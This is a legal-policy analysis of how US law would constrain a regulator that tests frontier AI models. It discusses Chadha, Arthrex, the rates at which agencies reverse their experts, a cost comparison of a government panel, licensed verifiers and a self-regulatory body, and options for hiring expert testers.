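The argument from necessity is based on the purpose of the Appointments Clause and the private nondelegation doctrine, which are supposed to make someone answerable for each decision. According to this argument, a Secretary who can't understand the tests will sign whatever arrives, so the public gains little from the signature. If the best testers won't give up their company jobs, the country has to choose between part-time experts with real power and oversight that nobody competent carries out.

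The Supreme Court's main answer is *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House then reversed that decision by its own vote, without the Senate or the President, as the immigration statute allowed. The Court struck down this "legislative veto". Chief Justice Burger wrote that being "efficient, convenient, and useful" does not by itself save a procedure that violates the Constitution.

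Justice White's dissent made a strong case that the legislative veto was necessary. Congress had put similar vetoes into nearly 200 statutes. White thought modern government required broad delegations to agencies, and that without the veto Congress would have to either stop delegating or give up control. His prediction was too pessimistic, since Congress kept delegating after 1983 and found lawful substitutes, including a 1996 law that lets it cancel a new rule by a resolution that the President can sign or veto.

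The Court repeated Burger's point in *Free Enterprise Fund*, which concerned a board Congress created to provide expert regulation of the accounting industry. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that the technical nature of the board's work was a good reason to protect it from politics. He made a similar argument about patent judges in *Arthrex*. His approach would give real weight to the need for expertise, but the majority rejected it in both cases.

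Practical need matters in some neighboring areas of law. The Court has let Congress give agencies broad goals partly because, as it wrote in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), Congress "cannot do its job absent an ability to delegate power". That reasoning supports a statute that gives the Secretary of Commerce wide discretion over frontier AI, but not one that gives the discretion to a trade body.

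Urgency can also justify acting before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court let city inspectors seize spoiled poultry before its owner could contest the seizure. An official could similarly suspend a dangerous model immediately if the developer had a prompt hearing afterwards.

The closest thing to a necessity defense is the "rule of necessity", which lets a biased decision-maker act if nobody else can. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court let federal judges decide a case about judges' pay because every possible replacement had the same interest. A regulator might argue that the rule applies because every qualified AI expert has ties to some developer, but the rule concerns bias, so it would not cure an invalid appointment. It also doesn't apply if an official without a conflict can make the decision, as the Secretary usually can.

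The recent litigation follows the same pattern. Public-health groups filed briefs in *Braidwood* warning that patients would skip screenings if insurers could charge for them. Supporters of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act pointed out that dozens of state commissions had failed to agree on doping rules. These were serious policy points, but the Justice Department built its defense in both disputes mainly on supervision. The challengers replied that a good program still needs a lawful structure, and the government did not really contest that.

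The necessity argument is also factually weak because it assumes the government has no other way to get the expertise, even though Congress controls federal pay and CAISI's budget. A court would have little sympathy for a shortage that Congress could end by spending roughly the amounts estimated above. Even Thomas calls the need for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) contestable.

The need for scarce expertise is therefore a good reason for Congress to use outside experts, but it does little to justify letting them decide without supervision. It may be the deciding factor when a statute is ambiguous, since judges tend to prefer a reading that lets a working program continue.

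### How often officials overrule their experts

Some critics suspect that final review is a formality. The figures vary a great deal from agency to agency.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagrees with its advisory panels fairly often. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) compared the agency's actions with the votes at 376 panel meetings held from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the panel's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the panel.

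The pattern is different for new drugs alone. Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA granted approval after about 97% of favorable votes but turned down only about two-thirds of the drugs that a panel had voted against. An AI panel's refusals are the decisions that companies would challenge, and the FDA's record shows that an official with enough staff will sometimes overrule such decisions.

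The Patent Office is at the other extreme. Soon after *Arthrex* gave its Director the power to review patent judges' rulings, parties filed well over a hundred requests for review. The acting Director granted two in the first months. Later Directors have been more active and have taken up some rulings without a request, so the rate of review depends heavily on who holds the post.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may be the most passive. The challengers in *Consumers' Research* said it had almost never substantively changed its administrator's projections, though informal exchanges before each filing make this claim hard to check.

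These differences have a lot to do with staffing. The FDA's own reviewers analyze a company's data before the panel meets, so the agency can form a view without the panel. The Patent Office has technical staff but uses review to catch unusual errors. The FCC's detailed rules leave little to dispute. Judging a frontier model is much closer to the FDA's work than to the FCC's, but CAISI has only about as many staff as one small FDA office.

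The law requires much less than the FDA does. An official needs only the power to change or reject the result and a fair chance to use that power, so a court would not count how often officials reversed results.

Good oversight needs an official who would notice a mistake, but reversal rates are a weak test of that when decisions are few. Suppose an AI panel makes twelve decisions a year and should be reversed 22% of the time, the FDA's rate. An alert Secretary would have about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of reversing none of them, so a year without a reversal would be a real warning. If the panel should be reversed only 2% of the time, that chance is 78%, and a year without a reversal means almost nothing.

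Repeating some of the tests is more informative. Suppose an assessor makes a serious mistake on one model in ten. If government staff fully retest three of the year's twelve models, chosen at random, they have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9^3) of finding at least one mistake. Retesting six raises the chance to 47%, and retesting all twelve raises it to 72%. Because even full retesting would find no mistakes in more than a quarter of years, staff should also retest any model whose first result looks odd and keep records for several years before judging an assessor.

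An official would also need to know how uncertain the results are. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) warns that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models and that the uncertainty in test results often goes unreported. A report that gives only "pass" or "fail" leaves the Secretary with little to review. She should see how the verdict would change with more attempts per task or a different tester.

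### Three designs compared

The three main ways to organize testing are a part-time panel in the Commerce Department, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), and a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The comparison below assumes that each must give a verdict before a developer may release a model and has the safeguards that courts are likely to want. The July text of the FRONTIER Act is milder, because an IVO's assessment does not delay a release. Most of the numbers are guesses, chosen to show how the designs differ.

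| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Models that need a verdict | 12 a year |
| Expert work on each model | 600 hours |
| Routine check by officials and their staff | 40 hours per model |
| Models refused | 3 of the 12 |
| Extra review of each refusal | 160 hours |
| Yearly inspection of a private assessor | 300 hours for each of three IVOs, or for one SRO |
| Time limits | 30 days for testing, then up to 30 days for an official to rule on a refusal |

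In every design, routine checks take 480 hours a year and refusals take another 480. The private designs add time for inspections. In the panel design, the Secretary spends a week on each favorable decision before it takes effect. In the other two designs, officials check favorable verdicts after the release and can reopen them.

| | Part-time panel | Licensed IVOs | SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hours a year | 7,200, from the government | 7,200, from private firms | 7,200, from the SRO |
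| Officials' review hours a year | 960 | 1,860 | 1,260 |
| Wait if the model passes | 37 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Wait for an official's ruling after a refusal | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Constitutional risk | Low, if the Secretary appoints the members and can change their decisions | Low for approvals, higher for refusals unless an official can reverse them quickly | Moderate while courts disagree about private enforcement |

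The panel design takes the most government time, but its 8,160 hours equal only four or five full-time people at 1,800 working hours a year each. The members could not do all of this work themselves. If the four with company jobs stay out of individual verdicts, the other five can supply 60 days each, or 2,400 hours. CAISI's staff would have to do the remaining 4,800 hours of expert work, with extra people in busy months.

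The result depends on the 600-hour figure, which probably covers only running existing tests. NIST's request suggests that the full work takes much longer. It would add 25 full-time staff in 2027 and double the target from four reports to eight, or more than 11,000 staff hours for each extra report. That overstates the time needed for one evaluation, since the new staff would also build new tests and study Chinese models. But if each model took 6,000 hours, the panel design would need about 40 full-time experts, more than CAISI seems to have now.

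At that scale the private designs look more attractive, though they save less than they seem to. If officials retested just a tenth of the work, they would need 7,200 expert hours of their own. An agency would need a competent testing team to supply those hours, and without one it would have to accept the private body's findings unchecked.

The table leaves out some drawbacks. IVOs would have more trouble than an agency getting classified information about threats, as Sexton points out in *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. An SRO would bring competing companies together to set rules, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit on such bodies. A statute would need to exempt safety work from antitrust law.

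The panel has political risks, because every design that satisfies the courts leaves the final decision to an official whom the President can dismiss. Sexton notes that direct regulation would let the executive branch decide whether a model is released, a power that a White House could abuse, and that federal agencies can be very slow. He adds that the IVO route doesn't fully avoid political interference either, since the Secretary of Commerce would still issue the order that suspends a model. The same is true of any SRO whose refusals need an agency's approval.

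For now the panel looks like the best choice, if CAISI gets more staff. There are only about five frontier labs, and Khan argues that with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The case for IVOs would be stronger if dozens of companies were releasing frontier models, and Congress could license a few IVOs now to handle extra assessments in busy months.

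### Hiring experts directly

Testers who only test and report do not need to be appointed as officers, so the government can hire them in any way that Congress allows. Several existing powers let it hire faster or pay more.

| Pay arrangement | Approximate yearly maximum in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington | $195,200 |
| Senior scientific and professional posts | $225,700 |
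| Critical position pay | $250,600, or more with the President's approval |
| Thomas's benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer | $1 million |

Critical position pay is for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise and that an agency can't fill otherwise. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, must approve it. It would raise a tester's pay to about a quarter of Thomas's benchmark, so it will mostly attract people who already want to serve.

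Direct-hire authority speeds up hiring when candidates are scarce by letting an agency offer a qualified person the job without the usual rating and ranking of applicants. In December 2023 the personnel office gave all agencies this power for several kinds of AI work. NIST has a separate authority to hire critical technical experts, which a Senate bill would extend through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

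Fixed terms may suit this field better than careers, because someone who left a lab four years ago may know little about how current models work. Kratsios told the House committee that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has long hired its program managers that way, usually for a few years. But a tester who expects to go back to the industry has a reason not to offend it. Nguyen and colleagues would rather make evaluation a stable profession, with scholarships for students who promise to work for the government afterwards.

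Congress can also lift the pay limits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own pay scale and funds itself with fees from the banks, but its staff still earn far less than $1 million.

The government could also fund a laboratory run by a contractor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department. Because its staff would not be civil servants, the laboratory could recruit from the same pool as the companies. Federal law limits how much of a contractor's salaries the government will reimburse, though an agency head can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. Like any contractor, the laboratory could run the tests but not decide what to do about the results.

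A short clause could do most of the work within CAISI itself.

> The Secretary may hire up to 30 people to test frontier models without regard to the civil service laws on hiring and pay. No one hired under this section may earn more than $500,000 a year, serve longer than four years, own shares in a frontier developer, or hold an agreement to return to one.

Paying thirty people the maximum salary would cost $15 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that an employee's full cost is about 1.8 times the salary, which brings the total to $27 million before computing costs. That equals NIST's entire request for CAISI, so Congress would have to provide more. The ban on shares and return agreements will deter some good candidates, since few people like to sell stock in a fast-growing company. But without the ban, CAISI could not have these hires work on most of the models it has to test.
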